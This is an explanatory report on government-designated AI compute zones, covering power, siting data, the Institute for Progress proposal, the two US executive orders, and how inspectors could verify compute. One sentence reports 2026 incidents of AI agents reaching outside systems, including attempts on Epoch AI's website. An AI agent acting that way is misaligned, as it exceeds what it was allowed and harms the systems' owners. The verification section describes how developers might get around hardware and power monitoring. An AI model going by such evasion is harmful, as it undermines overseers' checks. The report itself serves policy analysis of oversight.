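# Concentrating frontier AI compute and research in designated zones: effects on oversight, security, competition and local economies

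## What a designated AI compute zone is

A designated AI compute zone is an area that a government names for AI data centres, or sometimes for AI research, and where it gives firms advantages they could not get as quickly, or at all, elsewhere. Britain has its AI Growth Zones, the United States has opened some federal land, and Gulf states are courting developers with large campuses. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes China's Eastern Data, Western Compute programme, which steers where energy-hungry computing is located. In return for these advantages, a government may impose duties, called siting conditions, such as better security or regular reporting.

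An area becomes a designated AI compute zone only when a government decides it is one, however many data centres it already has. An empty site can become a zone on the day a minister announces it.

A zone can hold one AI data centre or many. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they run chips specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart. "Compute" is the processing capacity of those chips, and a compute cluster is a set of them linked so that they can work on one task.

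### What a government can offer

Governments can offer a zone roughly five things. Several of the examples below come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that proposed "Special Compute Zones" for the United States in 2025.

- Land: a US executive order of January 2025 made federal land available for AI data centres.
- Priority for power: IFP would place zones at coal plants that are about to close, because the heavy grid equipment already stands there.
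- Faster permits: IFP also wants "categorical exclusions" from the main US environmental law, which would let agencies finance projects without a full environmental review of each.
- Tax or price relief: according to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, long-standing fiscal incentives help to sustain the dense clusters in Virginia, Texas, Ohio and North Carolina.
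- Public investment: Gulf sovereign wealth funds can pay the construction costs up front, which spares the computing firms that outlay.

The definition of a zone is blurry at the edges, as tax breaks show. A statewide tax break is not a zone, though it may draw the same firms to the same counties as a zone would. It becomes a zone policy when the government ties it to a particular area within the state.

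### Why power comes first

To train a model, the chips process a very large body of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a query or carry out a task.

The two kinds of work suit data centres in different places. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over very fast links, so developers usually put them close together, which concentrates the electrical load in one place. Because no customer is waiting for a reply, the cluster doesn't need to be near a city and can go wherever there is enough electricity.

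Electricity matters more for its timing than for its price. IFP put the cost of building a data centre at about $45,000 per H100, the Nvidia chip the industry relied on most in 2023 and 2024. That is $11,250 a year over four years, while the power to run the chip cost about 5% as much, or $560 a year. On those figures, a chip that sits idle for three months waiting for a grid connection wastes around $2,800, as much as five years of its electricity. A firm can avoid part of that loss by timing its chip orders, and newer chips have different prices, but the gap is wide enough to explain why developers accept remote sites, and probably more expensive power, if the power comes sooner.

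Power is often slow to arrive. IFP says a new transmission line in the United States takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Developers look for ways around these delays. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the gas turbines for its Memphis site just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests it may have done so because approval would come faster there. The delays are also why IFP considers faster access to energy the most valuable thing the US government can offer an AI firm, and therefore what the government should bargain with.

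Inference depends more on being near users, because delay matters. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* attributes new sites in and near cities to inference, since connections there are good and responses are fast. A signal can travel 2,000 km through optical fibre and back in about 20 milliseconds. That delay may matter for a voice assistant, but it hardly matters for a software agent that spends an hour on a task.

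The buildings also don't divide neatly into training sites and inference sites. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). McKinsey expects inference to make up more than half of all AI compute by 2030. So a site that a government approves for training may well be used mostly to serve customers over its lifetime, and the case for putting it far from them could weaken over time.

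### How large the largest sites are

Firms rarely publish how much computing a site can do, so analysts measure its size by the electrical power it can draw. The largest sites are measured in gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 megawatts (MW). *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) compares one gigawatt to the output of a large nuclear reactor, or to the demand of a city of a million people. A site that size was an extreme case at the time, when a typical new data centre drew 10 to 20 MW. The paper estimated that 110 to 225 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 MW.

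Two AI sites have now passed one gigawatt. The table gives Epoch's latest estimates for the top five. "IT power" covers the computing hardware but not cooling. The last column gives the number of H100s that would match the performance of each site's chips.

| Site | State | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475 |
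| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

The ranking of the largest AI data centers by power capacity changes from month to month. Colossus 2 led in September 2026 with about 946 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records an October increase in the figure for New Carlisle from 910 to 1,037 MW, which put New Carlisle first on 6 November in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch has since put Colossus 2 back on top. These changes matter little because the top two differ by a factor of only 1.2, and Epoch estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

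Megawatts are also only a rough guide to compute. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but about a quarter more compute, because its chips do more per watt. The difference is larger still for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. With chips like those at Abilene, the same power would support the equivalent of about 210,000. A rule with a megawatt threshold will therefore cover sites with quite different amounts of compute.

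Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven. In 2025, IFP proposed zones for clusters of at least 5 GW, which it described as around 50 times the size of the biggest clusters then in existence. Five gigawatts is now about four times the size of Colossus 2. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest site under construction that Epoch tracks, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

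The five sites in the table add up to 4.4 GW, or 28% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites that Epoch covers, but each is in a different state. Texas has the most sites with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. Together, these five states have 37 of the 99 sites.

These counts leave out much of the world's AI compute. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch estimated that they held about 44% of the total. Nobody has published comparably good location data for the rest, much of which is presumably in smaller buildings that are harder to find. Most of the tracked sites are American, and Epoch sets a lower size threshold abroad to balance its coverage. The data show where the biggest known sites are, but they can't be used to calculate the share of the world's AI compute in Texas or in any zone.

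Chen and colleagues project that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific will hold over 90% of the leading firms' AI capacity, which is unsurprising because those three regions contain most of the world's economy. Their projection that fewer than ten American states and foreign countries will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity these firms' data centres use in 2030 is more informative. Both projections rely on a language model's reading of company reports, policy documents and news coverage, so they are forecasts of where firms seem likely to build rather than a count.

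### Three kinds of concentration

When people say that AI is "concentrated", they may mean that the data centres are in a few regions, that a few firms own them, or that the researchers live in a few cities. A zone directly affects where data centres are located, or where researchers are if the government designs it for research. It can make ownership either more or less concentrated.

On the available numbers, ownership is the most concentrated of the three. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But their sites are scattered. Epoch AI lists Google data centres in Nebraska, Iowa, Ohio, Texas, Oklahoma, Oregon, Nevada and several other states. Texas, by contrast, has sites belonging to several companies, including Oracle, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company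 CoreWeave. If a government put a new zone there and filled it with five competing firms, sites would become more concentrated, but ownership might not change.

AI developers also don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest. Anthropic even rents from a direct competitor, SpaceXAI, at Colossus 2. Frontier developers (those that build the most capable models) also share the world's compute with other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025.

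Most of the researchers work elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, while the largest sites they use are in Texas, Georgia, Indiana and Tennessee. A researcher can start a training run in Abilene from more than 2,000 km away. A zone for data centres brings construction crews, electricians and technicians to an area, but it gives scientists no particular reason to move there. Evidence about the benefits of research clusters therefore does not apply to such a zone without further argument.

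### What to compare a zone with

Many data centres had clustered together before any government designated an AI zone. Pilz and Heim found in 2023 that most data centres stood near major cities for fast connections, while large ones were increasingly going to remote places with space and power. Chen and colleagues describe the same shift, from sites spread out near users to dense clusters where energy is plentiful, the grid and fibre network are mature, and policy is stable. Epoch notes that many of the new American sites are close to major power infrastructure and fibre in the Midwest and the South. Governments gave tax relief in some of these places, but firms had strong reasons of their own to build there.

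This matters for each of the four questions that zones raise, which concern oversight, security, competition and the local economy. The oversight question is whether public bodies, auditors and citizens can more easily learn what a developer is doing, and change it, when its compute is in a known place under agreed conditions. A few large sites may be easier to guard, but they may also be better targets, and one grid failure could stop several of them. The advantages of a zone could open the market to smaller developers or go mainly to firms that are already large. The host area gains jobs and tax revenue, but it also supplies electricity, water and land and forgoes some taxes.

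In each case the useful comparison is with what firms would have built without the zone. Suppose firms build 1,000 MW in a new zone. If 700 MW would have come to the same place anyway and 200 MW would have gone to the next county, the zone gained 300 MW and the country gained 100 MW. The capacity that would not have come without the policy is called its additionality, and the 200 MW that the other county lost is called displacement. An announcement of "1,000 MW of investment" does not show how much is additional and how much is displaced.

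Measuring the effect of a designation requires a comparison with similar areas that were not designated, or another good estimate of what would have happened without it. Comparing the area before and after is not enough. The record for a single site is doubling every ten months, so almost any place with a large AI data centre will show steep growth from any starting date, whether or not it is in a zone.

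The right alternative to compare a zone with also depends on who is asking. For a county, it is the same land without the data centre. For a national security official, it may be the same cluster in another country, which is the comparison behind IFP's warning that American firms are looking to the Gulf for power. But IFP also says it is unclear how much of the planned capacity will go abroad, and it does not estimate what firms would build in the United States without its zones.

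Whether a zone attracts new data centre capacity is a separate question from whether it subjects firms to new conditions. If firms in the zone accept inspections or security standards they would otherwise have refused, it might be worth having even if all its data centres would have come anyway. A zone might also attract a lot of new capacity without imposing any binding conditions, which could benefit the local economy but leave oversight unchanged.

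## The policy argument: faster power in exchange for security conditions

Under IFP's 2025 proposal for Special Compute Zones, the US government would help AI firms get power and permits sooner for very large computing clusters. In return, the firms would have to protect their models against theft and sabotage by foreign states. President Biden ordered a related arrangement on federal land in January 2025. President Trump revoked that order six months later and offered faster permits without the security requirements.

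### Why firms might accept

Protection against the best state-backed hackers is expensive, and a firm that pays for it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public rather than on the firm that lost it. IFP therefore calls firms' low spending on security a market failure. It adds that firms lack the expertise to stop these hackers and would need help from the intelligence agencies.

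IFP bases its claim that firms underinvest on a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, which compared developers' security practices with the measures needed against various attackers. RAND concluded that protection against sophisticated attackers would take much more investment than firms seemed likely to make. The race between firms is a plausible explanation for this gap, but IFP doesn't measure its effect. If the real obstacle is a shortage of specialists, government help with security would matter more than bargaining over security conditions.

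A law that held every developer to the same standard would address the race more directly, since no firm could get ahead by skimping on security. IFP instead wrote its plan for the executive branch, using powers it believes the president already has. The drawback is that firms can decline, so the plan has to offer them enough to make accepting the conditions worthwhile.

The government would mainly offer faster access to power. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, it could move a zone's orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear to the front of the queue. It could also lend money for new kinds of power plant and shorten environmental reviews. Datta (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, argues in the talk *Compute in America* that the threat of lawsuits is a major reason permits take so long, because agencies spend years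 making their decisions safe from challenge. His example is the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and won its first approvals in 2019 and 2020, but litigation delayed its completion until 2024.

None of this strictly requires a zone. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of IFP argues that zones would help because fewer parties have to agree when the work is confined to a few areas, and because firms there can share the cost of grid equipment. Each zone would have room for clusters of at least 5 GW, and together the zones would eventually reach tens or hundreds of gigawatts.

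### What each side would do

IFP borrows most of its requirements from existing US standards for defence contractors, cloud providers and software makers. The table lists the requirements by type, alongside the help the government would give.

| Type | Standards for firms | Help from government |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and sensitive information | Level 3 of the Defense Department's contractor certification; NIST SP 800-171 | Background checks; monitoring for insider threats |
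| Networks and access | "Optimal" level of the federal Zero Trust model, which gives each user only the access a task requires | Help with secure design; a "red team" that attacks the site to find weaknesses |
| Cloud services | FedRAMP High, the federal baseline for highly sensitive unclassified data | Advice from intelligence agencies on theft, sabotage and disruption |
| Software | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and its AI supplement | A joint working group with industry |
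| Hardware and supply chain | FIPS 140-3, for equipment that protects sensitive data | Tracking and guarding of shipments; screening of devices; research on more secure chips |

IFP wants NIST, the US standards agency, to look for gaps in the hardware standards, because even the full list would not stop the most capable attackers. Meeting every standard in the middle column would therefore be a starting point, and much of the protection would have to come from the right column.

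The list also deals only with keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders away from the models, not with oversight. A firm could meet every condition without letting the government test a model for dangerous abilities or telling anyone what it was training.

### What a month of earlier power is worth

IFP doesn't estimate the cost of its security measures, but its data centre figures can be used to estimate how much earlier power would have to arrive for a firm to benefit overall. Suppose a firm has 100,000 H100 chips waiting for electricity and the security package costs 5% of its capital.

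- The data centre costs 100,000 × $45,000 = $4.5 billion.
- Spread over four years, that is about $94 million for each month the chips sit idle.
- The security package costs 5% of $4.5 billion, or $225 million.
- The package pays for itself if power comes $225 million ÷ $94 million = 2.4 months earlier.

The $45,000 price is a 2024 figure, but it barely affects the answer because the security package and the idle month are both fractions of the same capital, so the price and the number of chips cancel out. To break even, the firm needs to get power earlier by the security share multiplied by the equipment's useful life. With a 5% share and a 48-month life, that is 2.4 months. A 10% share would raise it to 4.8 months, while a 5% share with a three-year life would lower it to 1.8 months.

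The assumption that the firm has already paid for everything matters more. If a firm that sees a delay coming can put off two-thirds of the spending until the power is ready, an idle month costs about $31 million and the break-even point rises to 7.2 months. Running costs would also raise it. Guards, vetting and audits at $50 million a year would add $200 million over four years, which would raise the original 2.4 months to about 4.5.

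However, the calculation counts only wasted capital and leaves out the revenue the chips would have earned and the ground the firm would lose to its rivals. If the race is as intense as IFP believes, a leading developer might pay several times $94 million to start a month sooner.

Security work can also cause delays. If a zone delivers power six months early but vetting staff and screening equipment delay the opening by four months, the firm gains only two months, which is less than the 2.4 it needed.

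If part of the security cost is fixed, smaller firms take longer to earn it back. In the extreme case, where every site needs the same $225 million package, a firm with a million chips would earn back the cost in about a week, while one with 10,000 chips would need two years. The real cost surely lies between fixed and proportional to size, but a zone with high security standards and a 5 GW minimum would tend to suit the largest firms best.

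### Where the bargain can fail

All these months must be measured against the firm's next-best site, which may not be slow. IFP itself reported in early 2025 that American companies were increasingly looking at generating power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Developers converting a closed tile factory in Oregon into a data centre, for example, decided to build their own power source after learning that the local utility would first need a lengthy study. SpaceXAI's turbines across the state line from Memphis are a larger example. Every such alternative makes a zone with security conditions less attractive.

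A rival zone with looser security conditions, perhaps in the Gulf, would have a similar effect. IFP hopes that US export controls on chips and the greater risk of theft abroad will keep firms in the United States. That hope is reasonable while the controls last, but they don't prevent competition within the country, where one agency or state can undercut another.

Supporters of building AI data centres on federal land disagree about whether to require stricter security in return. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) called for stricter security there than at conventional data centres. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a national security think tank's comment to the Department of Energy, backed private data centres on the department's land and asked for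 no security conditions. If the Department of Energy took that advice while the Pentagon insisted on strict terms, firms would have a reason to prefer Department of Energy sites.

Someone has to check that firms meet the security conditions. IFP's main precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays firms to build semiconductor plants in the United States. IFP says applicants had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing or research in countries such as China and Russia. They also had to show how their plants would protect manufacturing secrets and research data. The Commerce Department can demand regular security reports, and can take the money back or impose penalties if a firm breaks the terms.

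The precedent shows that the US government can attach security duties to industrial aid and include a way to enforce them. It doesn't show that the duties prevented any thefts, and it applies only partly to a compute zone, because a firm can repay a grant but can't give back six months of earlier power. The government could threaten to cut off power to a cluster that falls short, but this would idle billions of dollars' worth of chips it had just helped to install, so the firm might well doubt the threat. Penalties would be more believable if the government could recall its loans, if the lease included fines, or if power arrived in stages as the site passed inspections. IFP doesn't specify penalties for its own zones.

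A new administration can also drop conditions set by the previous one. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends "removing all extraneous policy requirements" from projects with CHIPS funding. It doesn't name the requirements, and the security terms may not be among them, but a firm considering a costly commitment could reasonably wonder how long the government will enforce it.

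### The two executive orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their land for frontier AI data centres. Firms would compete for the sites, and each had to submit a security plan. Security was one of 16 listed criteria for choosing the winners, but the stronger duties were to come in the leases.

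The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) is the text of Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed on 23 July. Section 4 revokes Order 14141. The table compares what the two orders required of firms.

| Duty | January order (14141) | July order (14318) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, physical and supply-chain security | Leases must require technical standards, including for model weights | No duty |
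| Testing of models | Firms must sign an agreement on research and evaluations with the US AI Safety Institute | No duty |
| Investors | Firms must report them, and limit the role of anyone the departments object to on security grounds | No duty |
| Protection of computing hardware | Regulations within a year, with FedRAMP's high-impact standards and penalties | No duty |
| National-security assessments | Firms must take part in recurring assessments of models developed on the sites | No duty |

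The second order dropped all of the January order's specific security duties and contains only general security wording addressed to agencies. They must identify financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", and the Pentagon may lease land on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". A project that "protects national security" can qualify for help, but so can any AI data centre that adds more than 100 MW of new load, regardless of its security.

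The January order was in some respects better designed for oversight than IFP's list, because it included tests of the models themselves. It also told the Department of Energy to impose substantively the same hardware rules as the Pentagon, which addressed the problem of agencies undercutting each other. Its standards covered weights developed "at the site or in the course of work performed on the site". That wording might have protected a model's weights even at the other data centres that serve it to customers, although the leases would have had to make this clear.

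The order was still a plan when it was revoked. The hardware regulations were not due until nearly six months later, in January 2026. The departments also had to write the duties into leases only as far as they judged this consistent with their authority and with national security or the public interest. The order's short life is therefore weak evidence of whether firms would have complied.

IFP thought Order 14141's security requirements were too weak and its permitting help too vague. It also objected to the order's clean-power requirement, arguing that gas turbines would have to supply much of the electricity in the near term. It asked the new administration for an order that fixed these problems. The July order partly addressed permitting and dropped the clean-power rule, but it removed the security requirements instead of strengthening them.

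The July order also weakened the government's position in any later bargain. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits "on Federal and non-Federal lands", and it allows loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects wherever they are. A firm that can get much of this on private land without conditions has less reason to accept them in a zone.

The administration kept security as an aim. The White House plan, released the same month, calls for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure and for new technical standards for high-security data centres. Those standards are for military and intelligence use, however, so they would not automatically cover a commercial cluster that trains a frontier model. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan isn't formally binding and requires no specific action from agencies or companies.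 Agencies can still write security terms into individual leases, since the July order doesn't forbid it. Developments at the federal sites since then have therefore depended on the leases as well as the orders.

### Secrecy and public review

Under IFP's proposal, the government would know more about what happens inside a cluster, but neighbours could know less about the project. IFP suggests classifying some projects so that agencies could restrict public access to their environmental assessments. It acknowledges that this would limit opponents' ability to sue, because they would not know the details. It also suggests exempting projects from the Endangered Species Act based on a finding by the Secretary of Defense, and interpreting the Defense Production Act in a way that might let the government waive environmental review and override state and local rules such as zoning.

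IFP is responding to a real problem, as the ten years of Cardinal-Hickory show. Some of its milder proposals would leave more protection in place than critics might assume, because a project with a categorical exclusion still has to obey the Clean Water Act and other substantive laws. But the waiver would break with current practice, since Defense Production Act projects have so far had to undergo environmental review. An environmental assessment is one of the main ways residents can learn how much water a site will draw or what its turbines will emit. That information would presumably interest a foreign spy service much less than the network layout and the staff list.

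Order 14141 suggests that security duties don't require this much secrecy. It required protection for weights and hardware, but it also directed agencies to consult communities and publish the information needed to show that sites were complying with their air permits. It is unclear whether all this could have been done while still meeting the order's target of full operation by the end of 2027.

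The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, rejects the bargain altogether. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, it finds little justification for handing public land to private technology firms, because it sees no clear public benefit from the AI boom and doubts that data centres can reliably get the resources they need.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes conditions for such projects if Congress won't ban them. Public research institutions would own and run the data centres, and could not use them for weapons research, immigration enforcement or several other purposes. Any site that draws on local aquifers or regional power lines would need state and local approval, and communities could refuse it. The sites would run on renewable energy at all hours, pay the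 equivalent of the property taxes that federal land escapes, and report monthly to a federal agency with the power to enforce the terms.

The two plans conflict most sharply over local control. IFP favors federal land partly because local control is limited there, while the AI Now Institute wants Congress to restore that control. AI Now argues that Congress can do so by waiving federal facilities' immunity from state permits, as it already has in the Clean Air Act.

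Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the country needs these clusters. If frontier AI will shape the balance of military power, as IFP believes, a delay at home may give a rival an advantage, and avoiding that could justify some loss of public review. If the benefits are as doubtful as AI Now thinks, they don't justify that loss. Neither side resolves this question in its documents, and it can't be resolved with evidence about zones.

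AI Now's fallback would give the public much more say over any data centre it covered, but it would probably cover few frontier clusters. A private developer who can't own a site on federal land will look for private land, where the federal government has fewer benefits to offer or withhold. AI Now might count that as a success for public land, but people mainly worried about the theft of model weights would be no better off, because the same cluster would still exist with only the security its owner chose to buy.

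## Inspection and audit: what clustering makes easier to see

IFP's proposal and President Biden's order both assume that a government can influence AI developers through the hardware they use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest early account of why this might work. Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, which makes them hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and the paper gives four reasons why that makes them easier to govern:

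- Large clusters are detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power.
- Access is excludable, because an owner can refuse to sell or rent chips to someone.
- Capacity is quantifiable, because anyone who knows the number and type of chips can work out how many operations they can perform.
- The supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms controlling several steps in making the chips.

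A zone has no effect on the supply chain. It could help with the other three, because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and the landlord could write terms into the lease.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out compute keep records and check customers' identities, much as banks do. A provider's existing billing and technical data would probably show whether a customer's job was training or inference, and how much compute it used. But without the customer's code and data, the provider couldn't establish what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

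Heim and colleagues also treated the company, rather than the building, as the unit of oversight. A provider's records cover all its sites, so clustering those sites does little for a regulator who works from the records. Clustering mainly helps with inspections that have to be done in person.

### What satellites can find

Inspectors can find the largest data centres even if they are not clustered in a zone. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked how small a data centre could get before enforcement stopped working. They concluded that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their cooling equipment. A 2,000-square-metre building with an array of cooling towers stands out, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even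 one. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say they couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

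The smaller of those would be tiny next to IFP's 5 GW zones, and a government doesn't need satellites to find a site it has just approved. Compute outside the zones is harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that Epoch's catalogue of sites covers 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, while Epoch estimated in September that it covered 44% of total compute. By either estimate, more than half of the hardware is at sites missing from the catalogue. Ownership is better known, since Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the chips to a company.

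Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail, as better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. If it fails, inspectors will see only what owners choose to show them. This is a serious limitation for zones, because firms enter them voluntarily.

Remote sensing is more immediately useful for pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument, which scans the contiguous United States every hour, to measure emissions from Colossus 2's gas plant in Mississippi. Such measurements could help a regulator check whether an operator is complying with its air permit. But each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so two neighbouring plants with different owners could fall into the same one. In a dense zone, a regulator might easily measure total emissions but struggle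 to tell which operator was responsible for them.

### What a visitor can establish

An inspector inside the building can learn much more about the hardware, though not much more about the models.

| Question | What an inspector can check on site | What a fuller answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and of what type? | Racks and serial numbers | Delivery records and a register of chips at other sites |
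| How much power do they use? | Meters and cooling equipment | Records that match power to particular jobs |
| Who can enter? | Gates, badges, cameras and staff lists | Background checks |
| Which model is the developer training? | Very little | The developer's logs, code and data |
| How does the model behave? | Nothing | Access to the model for testing |
| Who uses it remotely? | The capacity of the network links | Account and traffic records |

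Power use illustrates the gap between the middle and right columns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, an average of 150 kW. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 needs several thousand times as much, so a run of BLOOM's size would be too small to notice in the site's total power use. A larger run would be noticeable, but Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study reports how often an inspector relying on power data would raise a false alarm.

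More detailed data make AI training easier to identify. Researchers have combined power readings with network traffic and chip activity to identify it with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, which means about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. They did this in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer who disguises the work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that an inspection regime would have to perform: checking that developers have described their declared work truthfully, and checking that there is no undeclared work. Site visits help more with the second, because an inspector can compare the chips in the building with the jobs the developer has reported. If the reported jobs need 60,000 chips and the building holds 100,000, the developer has to explain the other 40,000.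 Checking that the reported jobs were described truthfully requires examining the code, the data and the resulting model.

One paper describes six ways to check on AI developers. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Without much more research and testing, developers could probably get around all three. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These need less preparation, but whistleblower programmes and interviews work only if someone is willing to talk or can't lie well.

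A zone for data centres has a weakness here, because the people who know what a model is for, and what worried its testers, mostly work at the developer's offices. An electrician in Abilene may know that a building is running at full power without knowing which model is in it. Site inspection also has little bearing on the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems, such as the attempts on Epoch AI's website listed in its *Our latest work*, because those incidents did not depend on where the chips were.

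### How much travel and set-up clustering saves

Suppose an inspection team has 20 sites to inspect. It needs five days to set up in each region, including time for clearances and meetings with local officials, and then three days at each site.

- Across 20 regions, it needs 20 × 5 = 100 days of set-up and 20 × 3 = 60 days of inspection, or 160 in total.
- Across 4 regions, it needs 4 × 5 = 20 days of set-up and the same 60 days of inspection, or 80 in total.

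Clustering halves the inspection work, so a team with 200 working days a year could visit every site 2.5 times instead of 1.25, which matters if qualified inspectors are scarce.

The saving depends on the assumptions, though. If a proper inspection takes 30 days per site, because the team has to compare racks with logs, the totals become 700 and 620 days and the saving falls to 11%. If the team has to set up only for the first round, the second takes about 60 days, plus travel, whether or not the sites are clustered. The more lasting advantage may be that a regulator could keep permanent offices in four regions more easily than in 20.

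The saving is trivial in money terms. At an assumed $20,000 per team per day, 80 days cost $1.6 million. On IFP's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s wastes about twice that each day it sits idle. So travel and set-up costs probably aren't what keeps governments from inspecting data centres. Governments would need a legal right to enter and staff who know what to look for, and shorter distances provide neither. Shorter distances also don't give inspectors access to the developer's logs or models, or information about a twenty-first site outside the four regions.

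The five largest sites today are in five different states, so a government would also have to steer a lot of new construction into designated zones before its inspectors benefited much.

### Duties that follow the developer

The main duties that governments and developers have adopted so far apply to the company that develops a model, wherever its chips are. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for evaluation and fining the provider, wherever the model was trained.

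American measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, also focus on the developer. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. That month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. To be useful, such evaluators presumably have to work near the researchers, rather than at the data centre, and have access to their systems.

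This arrangement is sensible, since the developer has most of the information in the right-hand column of the table above. But regulators often have to trust what the developer tells them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

A count of chips could provide a rough check. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and used at 30% of that rate:

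- The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second.
- It reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 333,000 seconds, or just under four days.
- In 90 days it could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, or 23 times the threshold.

If a developer has used this cluster for 90 days and reports a single training run of 10^25 operations, that run accounts for only about 4% of the computation the chips could have done. The rest of the time may have gone to inference, small experiments or repairs, and the developer should have records of it. If the developer reports a run of 10^27 operations, either the figure is wrong or some of the training happened elsewhere. The regulator can't tell from the chip count which explanation is true, but it can ask the developer to account for the specific discrepancy.

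The United States once had a reporting rule tied to hardware. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, placed reporting requirements on cloud companies that hosted clusters with fast internal networks and more than 10^20 operations a second, about the peak capacity of the cluster in this example. The order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari takes the rule as evidence that this kind of reporting is workable, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to deceive the government.

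### What a zone could add

Developer-based rules leave this gap, so a zone may be most useful for verifying the physical facts behind a developer's reports. It could do this through permanent inspectors and lease terms.

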